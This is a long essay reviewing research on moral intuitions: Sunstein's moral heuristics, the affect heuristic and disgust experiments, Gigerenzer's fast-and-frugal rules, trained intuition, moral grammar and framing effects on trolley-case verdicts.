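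Another of his examples concerns companies that weigh lives against money. Suppose a car maker calculates that some precautions would cost $100 million and save four lives, and rejects them because it spends at most $10 million per life. People tend to punish such a company more severely than one that imposes a risk without doing the calculation. Sunstein attributes this to a rule against knowingly causing a death, which he calls the "cold-heart heuristic". People who break the rule in ordinary life are usually callous, but governments also build highways knowing that some drivers will die on them.

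Sunstein illustrates the rule with two imaginary companies, each with ten million customers and each able to remove a danger for $100 million. Company A knows that its product will kill ten people, while Company B knows that its product gives each customer a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Sunstein predicted, without collecting data, that people would punish A more severely. He sees no difference between the companies, and the arithmetic largely supports this view. Company B should also expect ten deaths. If the customers' risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000, so B can be almost as sure as A that its product will kill someone.

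Rachlinski observes that Sunstein seems at times to be inventing new heuristics. Psychologists had described availability as a general habit, so that whenever people judge how common something is, they should rely on how easily examples come to mind. Sunstein's rules are much more specific. This may be realistic, since different problems may prompt different short cuts, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. Anyone who dislikes a moral verdict can state a crude rule that would produce it and say that people must be using that rule. Sunstein concedes that critics might reasonably challenge some of his heuristics on this ground.

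Sunstein also admitted that moral error is harder to demonstrate than factual error. Tversky and Kahneman could use a count or a rule of logic to show people they were wrong, but Sunstein found it hard to think of a highly intuitive moral mistake that people would agree was a mistake once they reflected on it. He did not settle the matter by assuming that utilitarianism is true. Utilitarians could call the rest of morality a set of heuristics for maximising welfare, but their opponents could equally call utilitarianism a heuristic that usually works and sometimes goes badly wrong.

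For several of his examples, Sunstein relies on what he calls weak consequentialism, the view that the social consequences of the law are relevant, other things being equal, to what the law should be. In *On moral intuitions and moral heuristics*, a reply to critics, Sunstein (2005) maintains that we can identify moral errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. The airbag example may support this. The punishment examples need a stronger premise, because someone can agree that consequences are relevant and still think that what a wrongdoer deserves matters more.

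### The affect heuristic

Sunstein had listed many heuristics, but Sinnott-Armstrong, Young and Cushman proposed a single one, the affect heuristic, in which people judge an act wrong because it gives them a bad feeling. In *Lecture 02*, notes for a university course on moral psychology, Butterfill (2021) compares this to judging whether food is toxic by how its smell or taste makes one feel. A person's disgust at rotten meat is a fair guide to whether it contains toxins, even though she has not tested for them.

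Their argument starts from the claim that wrongness is inaccessible, meaning that people cannot readily detect it, on any plausible theory of what wrongness is. If an act is wrong when some alternative would have better consequences, a judge would have to forecast the effects of everything the agent might have done. If an act is wrong when it breaks a rule that nobody could reasonably reject, she would have to compare whole sets of rules from everyone's point of view. People often condemn an act within seconds, so they must be relying on something easier, and a bad feeling is available at once.

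The affect heuristic should apply to every kind of moral intuition, unlike Sunstein's rules, so it is easier to test. It is meant to explain why people judge an act wrong as well as how they punish it, while the outrage heuristic covers only the punishment. Unlike Gigerenzer's fast-and-frugal rules, it always works by unconscious substitution.

The supporting evidence comes from psychology and neuroscience. In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues reported that brain areas associated with emotion were far more active when people considered the footbridge case than when they considered the switch case. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgments and intuitions* cites this kind of research for the conclusion that feeling drives deontological intuitions, such as the rejection of pushing the man, more than it drives judgements based on consequences. If so, the affect heuristic may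 explain only some moral intuitions. Brain activity alone also cannot show whether people's bad feelings caused them to condemn the act or resulted from condemning it.

More direct evidence comes from experiments that make people feel disgust for a reason unrelated to the act they are judging. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust when they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". Participants then rated moral transgressions as more immoral if the description contained their trigger word. Simone Schnall and colleagues (2008) found that people gave harsher ratings after the researchers sprayed a foul smell. A filthy desk, a disgusting film clip and writing about a disgusting memory had the same effect, but only on people who usually paid close attention to their bodily sensations.

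Butterfill explains what such experiments would have to show by comparing them with a study of risk. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) asked people to judge how many deaths each of 24 types of cancer caused, how great a risk it posed and how much money society should spend to prevent one death from it. The researchers compared two possible substitutes. One was availability, measured by the cases in a participant's own social circle. The other was an affect heuristic for risk (which the *Glossary* distinguishes from the moral one), according to which the more dread you feel when you imagine an event, the riskier you judge it. Availability explained the estimates of deaths substantially better than dread did, but dread explained perceived risk and the value of preventing a death at least as well as availability.

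There was little doubt that participants in the study of cancer risks used a heuristic, because they did not know the mortality statistics. The study could therefore show which one they used. Experiments on disgust can likewise help to show which feelings affect moral verdicts, but Butterfill argues that they cannot establish that people use a heuristic at all, because that depends on whether wrongness is inaccessible.

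### Can we identify a substitute without knowing what wrongness is?

In the experiment with names, everyone could agree that fame and frequency are different things. Moral philosophers disagree about what wrongness is, and some theories tie it to feeling. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, mention the view that moral disapproval consists partly of disgust. If disapproval is a feeling, a person who consults her feelings to find out whether she disapproves of an act may be answering the question she was asked.

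Sinnott-Armstrong and his co-authors can reply that they do not need to choose among theories of wrongness if none of the plausible ones makes it accessible. Even on Kauppinen's view, only impartial emotions can reveal wrongness, and one person's passing revulsion is at best a rough guide to those. Some influences on moral judgement are also irrelevant on every serious theory. A smell in the laboratory does not make a stranger's lie worse, so if the smell changes the verdict, something other than wrongness has affected it.

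A person's own reflection can also be the standard for whether their intuition responded to the right thing. The people who came to reject the contact principle had, by their own judgement, responded to the wrong thing. This test does not require a theory of wrongness, but it cannot settle cases where people stand by their verdicts after reflection, as many do about the footbridge case.

The claim that wrongness is inaccessible has a weakness, because people can apply rules they cannot state, as speakers do with grammar. On the standard view in linguistics, speakers unconsciously work out the grammatical structure itself rather than a substitute for it. Butterfill draws on John Mikhail's work to suggest that people might work out wrongness in the same way. If so, the difficulty of explaining what makes an act wrong would not be evidence that wrongness is inaccessible.

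Butterfill does not accept Mikhail's account as it stands, because the order in which people read a pair of dilemmas can change their verdicts. This should not happen if they identify the structure of each case correctly and apply their principles consistently. He concludes that neither side has established its case. That seems right, and it leaves the argument for the affect heuristic without support for its premise that people need to substitute an easier question for the moral one.

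### Are intention and causation substitutes?

Mikhail bases his positive case on patterns in people's verdicts. Many people would allow someone to turn a runaway trolley onto one person to save five, but would forbid a surgeon to kill one person for organs that would save five. Mikhail argues that the cases differ, even though one person dies and five live in both, because the surgeon commits "purposive battery", a deliberate and harmful use of someone's body, and the person who turns the trolley does not. He holds that the harms people recognise can only be described in technical legal terms, so their unreflective judgements must involve analysing who did what and for what purpose.

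If he is right, these people have not answered an easier question. Courts and most moral theories treat whether an agent caused a death, and whether she intended it, as relevant to whether she acted wrongly. As with the footbridge, only someone who already denies that causation and intention are relevant can call them substitutes for the moral question.

One reply is that intention and causation may affect the verdict through feeling. A person learns that the surgeon means to kill his patient, is horrified, and condemns the act because of that horror. If so, showing that intention matters does not count against the affect heuristic. Young and Cushman both helped to propose the heuristic and have also studied how intention affects moral judgement, so they evidently regard the two as compatible. But the more accurately a person's horror responds to intention, causation and harm, the less relying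 on it looks like a mistake.

There is also reason to be careful when intuitions match moral principles. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that people's judgements often fit principles they cannot state, and that some of these patterns are established by early childhood. They infer that our principles get their content from our judgements, and not the reverse. Philosophers often test a principle by its fit with intuitions about cases. An intuition's agreement with the doctrine of double effect may therefore show only that philosophers built the doctrine to fit such intuitions, so it does not independently confirm that the intuition responds to wrongness.

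Some studies test whether feelings or beliefs about harm better predict moral judgements. Landy and Goodwin describe a 2011 study by Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman in which a character could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. Participants' beliefs about which choice would cause the least harm, broadly understood, were the best predictor of their judgements, better than whether they felt more disgust at the incest or more sympathy for the potential victim. An earlier study by members of the same group was about a dinner party guest who spits into a napkin. Beliefs about whether anyone was negatively affected predicted condemnation better than disgust did.

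Not all the evidence supports this. In most of Stanley and colleagues' taboo stories, disgust was more closely related to condemnation than perceived risk was. All these findings are correlations, so they cannot show what caused the verdicts. But the incest and napkin studies make it unlikely that people settle every moral question by simply comparing bad feelings.

### Does the feeling come before the verdict?

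A person may feel disgusted because she has already judged an act wrong. In *Emotion and moral judgment*, Avramova and Inbar distinguish increasingly strong claims about emotion. The weakest, that emotion can follow from moral judgement, is uncontroversial. Landy and Goodwin call this "elicitation". They use "amplification" for the claim that disgust makes people condemn a transgression more harshly, and "moralization" for the claim that disgust is enough to make people condemn an otherwise neutral act. Taken literally, the affect heuristic predicts moralization, because it requires only a bad feeling.

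Landy and Goodwin combined the results of experiments on incidental disgust, which is disgust caused by something unrelated to the act being judged. They found 51 studies, 20 of them unpublished, with 5,102 participants, and used 50 of the studies to estimate amplification. The table gives the results in standard deviations. A positive number means that disgusted people judged more harshly, and researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small.

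| Studies of amplification | Number | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Published | 31 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Unpublished | 19 | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, corrected for missing studies | 31, plus 10 imputed | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

The last row is corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Small studies with large effects were more common in the published literature than chance would explain. When Landy and Goodwin used a statistical method to fill in the results that seemed to be missing, the effect disappeared. Even the uncorrected figure of 0.11 means disgust explained only about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements.

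They regard 0.11 as an upper limit because many of the experiments may have provoked moral disapproval along with disgust. In the film clip that several studies used, a drug addict searches a filthy public toilet for his drugs, and viewers may disapprove of him. Participants at the dirty desk may have been annoyed with the experimenter who put them there. Either reaction could make people's later judgements harsher even if disgust had no effect.

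The results for moralization are slightly more favourable to the affect heuristic. Across 13 studies in which people judged acts that were not moral violations, disgust had an average effect of 0.21. But only the published studies showed a reliable effect, and the same problems of method apply. Bad tastes and smells amplified condemnation more than disgusting pictures did, while imagining or remembering something disgusting had essentially no effect.

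Butterfill originally told his students that the experiments by Schnall and colleagues were good evidence, supported by similar studies and a favourable review. After coming across Landy and Goodwin's analysis and other criticism, he added to his notes that "we appear to have only weak evidence". Schnall and colleagues have contested the analysis.

People who are easily disgusted tend to be harsher moral judges. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found an average correlation of 0.23 between proneness to disgust and harshness of judgement in data from 72,443 people. This doesn't show that disgust makes people harsher. Landy and Goodwin point out that strict people may be quicker to notice poor hygiene in others, and so feel disgusted more often. Political conservatism might also increase both. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) leaves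 open whether people who call a swindle disgusting feel the same emotion as they do towards rotten food.

Defenders of the affect heuristic can still reasonably reply that their theory concerns how a person feels when she thinks about the act, and a bad smell has nothing to do with the act. The smell can influence her verdict only if she mistakes the disgust it causes for a reaction to the act. People who know why they feel sick may discount the feeling. Schnall and colleagues offered this explanation for a pilot study in which participants put their arms into a gooey substance and judged no more harshly afterwards. It doesn't explain every result, because one of the largest effects in Landy and Goodwin's data came from a study in which people drank something bitter, and they almost certainly knew where the taste came from. But anger, horror or disgust at the act itself could still drive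 moral verdicts, and Landy and Goodwin accept that their analysis cannot rule this out.

To test that possibility, researchers have to change how people feel about an act without changing what they believe about it. Wheatley and Haidt's hypnosis experiment came close, because people felt the disgust as they read about the transgression and had no obvious source to attribute it to. David and Olatunji (2011) tried something similar without hypnosis. They conditioned people to feel disgust at the word "part", then put it into half of their descriptions of moral transgressions. The word did not change how wrong people judged the acts to be.

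## When do quick rules and trained responses judge well?

A verdict can come from a short cut or a gut feeling and still be right. Researchers who study attribute substitution, in which a person unknowingly answers an easier question than the one asked, mostly look for the errors that short cuts cause. Gigerenzer and his collaborators expect many short cuts to succeed, and they study when each one does. Other writers compare moral intuition to the trained judgement of an experienced nurse. On the last two views, how far to trust a verdict given without reasons depends on where the judge acquired her way of judging and where she is now using it.

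### The parts of a fast-and-frugal heuristic

In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer build these heuristics from three parts. A search rule fixes which cues, or pieces of information, a person looks up and in what order. A stopping rule determines when she stops looking. A decision rule turns what she has found into an answer.

One such heuristic for choosing between two options is Take The Best. Someone using it to predict which of two tennis players will win a match checks cues in order of their validity, meaning how often each one points to the right answer. She stops at the first cue that separates the players and picks the one it favours. If her best cue is whether a player is a past champion, and only one of them is, she picks that player without checking weaker cues such as recent results, even if all of those favour the opponent.

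A fast-and-frugal tree uses the same parts to sort a single case into one of two categories. Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, reports that British magistrates appear to decide in this way whether to grant bail. A simplified tree of this kind might have three questions:

1. Does the prosecution oppose bail? If so, refuse it. If not, go on.
2. Did an earlier court refuse bail? If so, refuse it. If not, go on.
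3. Did the police hold the defendant in custody? If so, refuse bail. If not, grant it.

Suppose a man charged with theft has a steady job, no criminal record and a sick mother who depends on him. The prosecution does not oppose bail, so the magistrate goes on to the second question, whether an earlier court refused bail. One did, so she keeps him in custody without asking the third question. His job and his mother play no part in her decision. If someone asked her why she decided as she did, she might say only that he seemed a poor risk.

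This imaginary decision tree takes seconds to use, and its accuracy depends entirely on how well prosecutors, courts and police judge. If they are careless or prejudiced, the magistrate repeats their mistakes.

### Why leaving out information can help

Gigerenzer argues that a short cut can sometimes be more accurate than a method that takes more effort, although most people assume that it gives up some accuracy to save effort. His main example is the economist Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of finding the best way to spread money across investments. When Markowitz invested for his own retirement, he instead divided his money equally among N investments, a rule known as 1/N.

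To use the full method with 50 investments, an investor has to estimate the average return of each, how much each return varies, and how each of the 1,225 pairs moves together. She has to estimate all of these from past prices, which vary a lot by chance. DeMiguel and colleagues (2009), whose work Gigerenzer cites, found that 1/N did better than the full method on several financial measures, even when the method had ten years of data. With 50 investments, the method would need about 500 years of data to do better than 1/N.

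Statisticians explain such results by dividing a method's average squared error into three parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance + unavoidable noise

Bias is how far the method's average answer is from the truth. Variance is how much its answers would change if it had learned from a different sample. A simple rule often has a large bias because it leaves out things that matter, but little or no variance. A flexible method has less bias, but with little data it fits chance patterns as if they were real.

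Whether a simple rule judges better than a flexible method can depend on how much data is available. Suppose the simple rule is always wrong by 2 units, so its squared error is 4. The flexible method is right on average, so its average squared error equals its variance, which is 40 divided by the number of past cases it has learned from. That error is 8 after 5 cases, 4 after 10, and 2 after 20, so the simple rule is better with fewer than 10 cases and worse with more.

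Gigerenzer and his collaborators call the fit between a heuristic and its surroundings ecological rationality. According to Todd and Gigerenzer, Take The Best does well when the best cue is much more valid than the next and the cues largely repeat one another. If the cues are independent and about equally useful, counting how many favour each option works better. An even simpler rule is to pick the option one recognises. Predictions based on which players amateurs recognised were right for 72% of men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, compared with 69% for the experts' ratings. The rule works because people talk about winners. It would fail for judging the population of Chernobyl, which is not famous for its size, and few people use it in that case.

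Moral decisions, too, are often based on sparse and noisy data. A politician who wonders whether to break a promise has to estimate how voters, allies and opponents will react over many years, and she may favour the estimates that suit her. She might do less harm by following the rule "keep your promises", though it ignores most of the facts. But comparing moral rules is harder than checking which portfolio earned more or which player won, because a researcher would first need to know which outcomes to count as successes.

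### Defaults, peers and the police battalion

Gigerenzer's best-documented moral example is organ donation. According to Johnson and Goldstein (2003), about 28% of Americans and 12% of Germans were potential donors, compared with 99.9% of people in France and Austria. Gigerenzer doubts that the French are so much more generous. In Germany and most American states, people had to sign up to become donors, while in France and Austria everyone was a donor unless they opted out. He thinks most people in all these countries followed the same rule: "If there is a default, do nothing about it."

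Ignorance does not seem to explain the difference. The Netherlands, another country where people had to sign up, sent 12 million letters about donation to a population of 16 million, with practically no effect. Opinions about donation don't explain it either. In a survey, 69% of Danes and 81% of Swedes said they would be willing to donate, but about 4% of Danes and 86% of Swedes were potential donors.

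Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which Americans imagined moving to a new state and could confirm or change their donor status. More than 80% ended up as donors when being a donor was the default, and about half as many when it was not. Changing the default took no effort, so laziness cannot fully explain the difference. Gigerenzer suggests that people follow defaults because this coordinates a society, but the experiment did not test that idea.

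Being a potential donor is also different from donating. Abadie and Gay (2006) estimated that donation rates were 25% to 30% higher in countries with an opt-out system, after allowing for other factors such as fatal road accidents. That would save many lives, but it is much smaller than the difference between 12% and 99.9%.

These studies show that a simple rule can govern conduct with serious moral consequences, but not that it produces moral judgements. A Dane who approves of donation but never signs up, for example, has not judged donation to be wrong. *Moral Satisficing* is mainly about behaviour, but Gigerenzer claims in *The Intelligence of Intuition* that intuition in general is based on the unconscious use of heuristics. To support this claim for moral intuitions, researchers would have to show that the same rules change what people judge to be right.

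Gigerenzer avoids the term "moral heuristic" because he thinks the same rules guide decisions whether or not people regard those decisions as moral. In the German town of Schönau, almost everyone stayed with renewable electricity when it was the default, though nearly half had strongly opposed its introduction. In towns where ordinary electricity was the default, only about 1% chose the renewable kind. Drivers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey chose between the same two insurance policies. The more expensive policy was the default in Pennsylvania, where 79% bought it. In New Jersey, where the cheaper policy was the default, 30% bought the more expensive one.

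He lists three other rules that can coordinate groups. Each can serve a moral goal in one setting and defeat it in another.

| Rule | Where it serves a moral goal | Where it defeats one |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the default in place | People who approve of donation are donors unless they opt out | People who approve of donation have to sign up, and most never do |
| Do what most of your peers do | The peers give to charity | The peers discriminate against a minority |
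| Divide a resource equally | Parents divide each day's attention between two children | Parents divide each day's attention among three |
| Be kind first, then copy the other person's last action | Both people start out kind | One hostile act starts a feud |

Parents who divide their attention equally among the children at home every day can still treat them unequally over their childhoods. Suppose the children are born three years apart and leave home at 18. If there are two, each has the parents' full attention for three years and half of it for fifteen, which adds up to 10.5 years' worth. If there are three, the eldest and youngest each get 8.5 years' worth, but the middle child gets only 7 because that child never has the parents alone.

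Gigerenzer (2008), in *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics*, gives a darker example. In 1942, Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg, carried out mass shootings of Jews in occupied Poland. Before the first massacre, its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, offered to excuse men who did not feel up to the task, but most stayed. Browning (2024), in *Ordinary Men*, estimates that perhaps 10% of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. Illinois State University, in a report on one of his lectures, gives the battalion's size as about 450, so at most about 90 men did not kill.

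Gigerenzer argues that many of the men followed the rule "Don't break ranks", which for them outweighed the rule against killing innocent people. A man who stepped out would have looked weak and left his comrades to do more of the killing. But Browning treats conformity as one of several causes, along with racism, careerism and deference to authority, and says that none applies without qualification. Nobody can rerun the massacre with one cause removed, so the evidence for "Don't break ranks" is weaker than that for the default rule.

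An experiment by Jerry Burger (2009) suggests that peers do not always have so much influence. He partly repeated Stanley Milgram's studies, in which an experimenter told people to give a learner what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. In Burger's version, 70% were willing to go on after the 150-volt level. When participants had first seen another person refuse to continue, 63% still went on. Gigerenzer says that a rule to obey authority conflicts here with a rule to imitate peers. He may be right, but a theory with many rules has to predict which one people will use. Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that it is an open question how people select a heuristic to suit their surroundings.

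Gigerenzer holds that a rule such as "Don't break ranks" is neither good nor bad in itself, since it can also keep a fire crew together in a dangerous building. He does not mean to excuse the policemen. If he is right about the rule, the way Trapp made his offer mattered, because a man had to step out in front of his comrades to avoid killing. If Trapp had asked for volunteers to do the shooting, the same reluctance to stand out would have kept men from killing.

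### What does it mean for a moral rule to work well?

Gigerenzer measures a heuristic's success by how far it achieves a given moral goal, and says his theory does not specify which goals people should have. He also suggests, following Darwin, that one original function of morality was to hold groups together. By that standard, "Don't break ranks" worked very well in Poland. Anyone who says it failed there is relying on a moral standard from outside the study of heuristics. Gigerenzer accepts this, writing that heuristics explain what people do and "are not normative ideals".

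In *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong*, Sunstein (2005) replied to Gigerenzer that heuristics operate in morality and lead to moral errors. Gigerenzer could agree with much of this, since he also thinks the rules people follow can lead them to do terrible things. The two differ over what counts as an error and how to recognise one.

In *Moral Satisficing*, Gigerenzer objects to a tradition that treats maximising as the ideal and short cuts as departures from it. He includes Kahneman and Sunstein in this tradition. People can find the best option only in what he calls a small world, where they know every option, consequence and probability. Real moral problems are seldom like this. He adds that trying to come as close as possible to the ideal may not help. The economic theory of the second best shows that if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the others may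 make things worse.

This is a good argument against telling people to calculate, but it doesn't count against judging their rules by the consequences. A utilitarian can advise people never to calculate and still hold that "keep your promises" is a good rule because it makes people happier. Gigerenzer's own claim that 1/N beats the full method similarly depends on comparing results.

Sunstein says that treating moral problems as arithmetic is contentious, and he again advises against making contentious claims about what morality requires. That advice is hard to follow. Fried, in *Moral heuristics and the means/end distinction*, points out that a heuristic is a means to some end, and asks how anyone can tell whether a moral intuition is a means to some further principle or a principle in its own right.

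Suppose a woman promises a dying friend that she will scatter his ashes on a distant mountain. Nobody else knows about the promise, and keeping it will be expensive. She feels that she must go. If promises matter only because they allow people to trust one another, her feeling comes from a useful rule that gives the wrong answer here, where no trust is at stake. But her feeling is correct if a promise binds her whatever the consequences. Psychologists could find out everything about how the feeling arose and still not know whether it was correct.

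The problem is smaller when we can judge people's choices by their own goals. Parents who want to give their children equal time can see that dividing each day equally does not achieve this, and Danes who want to be donors can see that doing nothing won't make them donors. Evidence about heuristics and the settings in which people use them can show such people that they are failing to achieve their goals. In the footbridge case, people disagree about the goal, so this kind of evidence cannot settle which verdict is right.

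### Intuition as a trained response

Long practice can also enable a person to judge quickly and well. Allman and Woodward give an example from the psychologist Gary Klein. A new nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit was looking after a premature baby. She had noticed that the baby was lethargic and had a lower temperature than before, but the temperature was still in the normal range and she thought the baby was stable. An experienced nurse walking past thought the baby "just looked funny". The baby's skin was mottled and her belly was slightly rounded. The experienced nurse alerted a doctor, who found an early infection that would probably have killed the baby without immediate treatment.

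Allman and Woodward explain that such a nurse has seen many babies, judged which ones were ill and then found out from tests whether she was right. Over time her judgements improved, though she may not be able to say which signs she relies on. The new nurse had seen several of the signs but had not put them together. Unlike Take The Best, which stops at one cue, the experienced nurse combines many cues at once because she has had far more cases to learn from.

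This kind of learning can work through feelings. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw cards from several decks to win or lose money. Some decks offer large wins but lose money overall, while others offer smaller wins and make money. Most people start to avoid the bad decks before they can explain why, and their skin shows signs of stress when they are about to draw from one. Their past wins and losses have given the decks an emotional value. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area involved in emotion, do not show these signs of stress. They keep drawing from the bad decks, sometimes even after they realise they are losing money.

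Allman and Woodward think that many moral intuitions come from similar learning about other people. To act well, a person must anticipate how others will feel and what they will do in response, often with little time and information. She does this partly by simulating their emotions in herself. If she imagines humiliating a prisoner and feels revulsion, she may be responding to what the treatment would do to him, which a list of harms and benefits might leave out. Allman and Woodward argue, for example, that the American officials who authorised sexual and religious humiliation of prisoners in Iraq failed to foresee how the prisoners would experience it, how far guards would go once they had permission, and what would happen when the public found out.

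Allman and Woodward take some of their evidence from Koenigs and colleagues (2007), who studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, another area involved in emotion. These patients were more willing than other people to sacrifice one person to save several in hard dilemmas such as the footbridge case, but their verdicts in easier dilemmas were normal. The damage came before the verdicts, so this is better evidence than a brain scan that emotion helps produce the footbridge verdict. Allman and Woodward suggest that people rely on trained feelings when they have no simple rule to apply.

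The patients did not necessarily judge worse, and a utilitarian might say that they judged better, because no feeling distracted them from the number of lives. Allman and Woodward reply by describing another patient, who had had frontal damage since childhood. She watched an interview with a concentration camp survivor. He and two other boys had promised to stay together whatever happened, but when German soldiers shot one of them for limping, the others were too frightened to protest. Most people name guilt and shame among the survivor's strongest emotions. The patient named pain, anger and sadness, and explained her moral verdict by saying that either three people would die or just one. Even someone who agrees with her verdict can see that she missed something about how the survivor felt. But one patient's case cannot show how often emotion improves other people's verdicts.

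If intuitions come from experience, they should be most reliable about situations like those the person has learned from. Allman and Woodward would therefore give more weight to US Senator John McCain's views on torture than to Vice President Dick Cheney's, because McCain had been tortured as a prisoner of war. They give little weight to anyone's intuition about a "ticking bomb" case, in which torture is certain to reveal where a bomb is and will never be misused afterwards, because nobody has learned from such cases. A person may react to the imaginary torture as she would to real torture, and may be unable to adjust her reaction even if she knows how the two differ.

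The same problem arises with the footbridge case. In real life, someone who pushes a stranger off a bridge kills him and almost certainly saves nobody. An aversion to pushing people off bridges is therefore an excellent response, even if it is wrong in the thought experiment.

### Do moral mistakes teach anything?

A nurse can become an expert only if her surroundings are regular, so that a sign such as a rounded belly means much the same in one baby as in the next. If someone secretly rearranged the decks in the Iowa Gambling Task after every draw, nobody would learn which ones to avoid. The nurse also needs good feedback. Kauppinen, citing Kahneman and Klein's work on expert intuition (2009), says that the feedback must be immediate and unambiguous.

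Kauppinen argues that moral intuition fails the second condition. Suppose a teacher breaks a promise to a student because he wants a rest, and feels that this is acceptable. A nurse who misses an infection will see the baby's fever get worse, but Kauppinen thinks nothing comparable will happen to the teacher. His mistake may hurt the student without showing him that he was wrong. People can keep mistaken moral views all their lives, especially if those around them share them. Kauppinen thinks this objection defeats the comparison with experts.

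People can get feedback about many of the facts that morality depends on. A man who makes a cruel joke may see his friend's face fall and learn that such jokes humiliate people. Almost every moral theory counts humiliation as a reason against an act. Similarly, Allman and Woodward avoid choosing a moral theory and say that trained intuition can make people more sensitive to things that any good moral decision should take into account, such as what others feel and how they will react.

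This answer defends only part of the comparison. It supports trusting an experienced person's sense that a plan will humiliate someone or that an official will abuse a new power. It gives much less support to her sense of how to weigh one consideration against another. In the trolley cases the facts are fixed, so the only task left is to weigh the considerations, and no experience has ever shown anyone that they weighed them wrongly.

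Even feedback about feelings can be poor, because the student may hide her disappointment from a teacher who marks her work. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. A policeman in Battalion 101 risked his comrades' contempt if he refused to shoot and kept their approval if he took part. If he learned from their reactions, he learned to find killing easier. Any learner that depends on other people's approval, including an AI system trained on human verdicts, faces a similar risk.

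*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, an article in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy, considers the argument, made by Woodward and Allman and by the philosopher Peter Railton, that moral intuitions are products of sophisticated, rational learning systems. The article accepts that the learning is surprisingly sophisticated, but denies that this entitles philosophers to use their intuitions in arguments without giving reasons to trust them. This seems right, because a system can learn rationally and still reach false conclusions if its evidence is misleading. A child in a racist society, for example, may learn accurately whom the adults around her despise and wrongly conclude that those people deserve it.

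Allman and Woodward can accept most of this. They compare an intuition to an alarm bell, which is a reason to look for something wrong but not proof that there is anything to find. A person who feels uneasy about a deck of cards should examine the deck, and a person who feels uneasy about a policy should look for what might be wrong with it. If she finds nothing at first, they advise her to look harder before she dismisses the feeling. She can't find out whether the feeling reflects anything morally important by scrutinising the feeling itself.

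Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, accepts that people's emotions are often unreliable, but argues that a habit of basing moral beliefs on them can still be reliable if people notice warning signs, such as bad moods, feelings of doubt, shame about their own anger, and other people's reactions. Suppose that 60 of a person's 100 emotional reactions are accurate. She notices warning signs for 32 of the 40 inaccurate ones and 6 of the accurate ones, and forms no belief in those cases. She is left with 54 true beliefs and 8 false ones, so about 87% of her beliefs are true.

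These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how well people detect their inaccurate emotions. Hutton claims only that his approach works for someone who is moderately virtuous and has practised noticing the signs. But that person needs feedback to learn which signs to trust, so part of Kauppinen's problem remains. Other people's reactions are also least helpful when a whole community is mistaken. In Battalion 101, the men who refused to kill would have received most of the social warning signs.

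### Hidden rules

Moral grammar is the view that unconscious rules produce moral verdicts much as rules of grammar produce sentences. Mikhail, Hauser and Susan Dwyer have defended versions of it. They hold that people are born with a capacity for moral judgement that works by applying rules rather than by association or feeling. The doctrine of double effect may be one of these rules. Because supporters of moral grammar think this capacity is innate, they do not need to explain how people learn from moral mistakes.

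Gigerenzer rejects this view. He says brain studies have found no area or pattern of activity specific to moral decisions, and that many of the values Hauser treats as universal are modern Western ones. In some societies, parents have sold children into slavery and felt entitled to do so. A defender could reply that an innate capacity for grammar allows people to learn very different languages, so a moral grammar might also allow very different moral codes. But a theory that allows such different codes is harder to test against the facts about other societies.

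Kauppinen argues that even if the theory of moral grammar is true, it does not show that people's moral verdicts are true. The rules that English speakers follow largely determine what counts as correct English, so a speaker who applies them properly gets it right. But someone who gives a moral verdict claims that an act really is wrong. A person who believes that all such claims are false could accept that people have a moral grammar, and say that it leads them to make the same mistakes systematically. To rule this out, a defender of moral grammar would have to argue that an act is wrong simply because the shared rules forbid it. That is a claim about the nature of morality, and no pattern in people's verdicts could establish it.

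## How much do moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details?

Researchers have no agreed list of true moral verdicts to check intuitions against, but they can still catch some mistakes by describing the same act in two ways. Suppose a woman reads that turning the trolley will kill one person, and says it is wrong. If she had read that turning it would save five, she would have said it was permissible. The act and its outcome are the same in both descriptions. If the facts determine whether an act is wrong, one of the two verdicts must be false, even if we can't tell which.

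A framing effect is a change of verdict caused by wording or order when the facts stay the same. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, compares wording to accent. Someone who condemns an act in a story should still condemn it if the story is told in a Scottish accent, because the accent has nothing to do with right and wrong. The choice between the words "kill" and "save" seems equally irrelevant.

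### Wording and order

In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people the switch case and varied the wording of the options. People rated each option from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree), with no zero. The table shows the two wordings and the average ratings for throwing the switch, as reported in Thomas's *The Non-moral Basis of Cognitive Biases of Moral Intuitions* (2008).

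| Wording | Throwing the switch will result in | Doing nothing will result in | Average rating for throwing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | "the death of the one innocent person on the side track" | "the death of the five innocent people" | −0.78 |
| Save | "the five innocent people on the main track being saved" | "the one innocent person being saved" | +0.65 |

The averages fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, but both are close to it, and they do not show how many people would have changed sides. In a second study, Petrinovich and O'Neill varied the order of the dilemmas. Order affected the answers when all the problems were the same kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other series. They concluded that framing effects "were not always large nor did they always appear".

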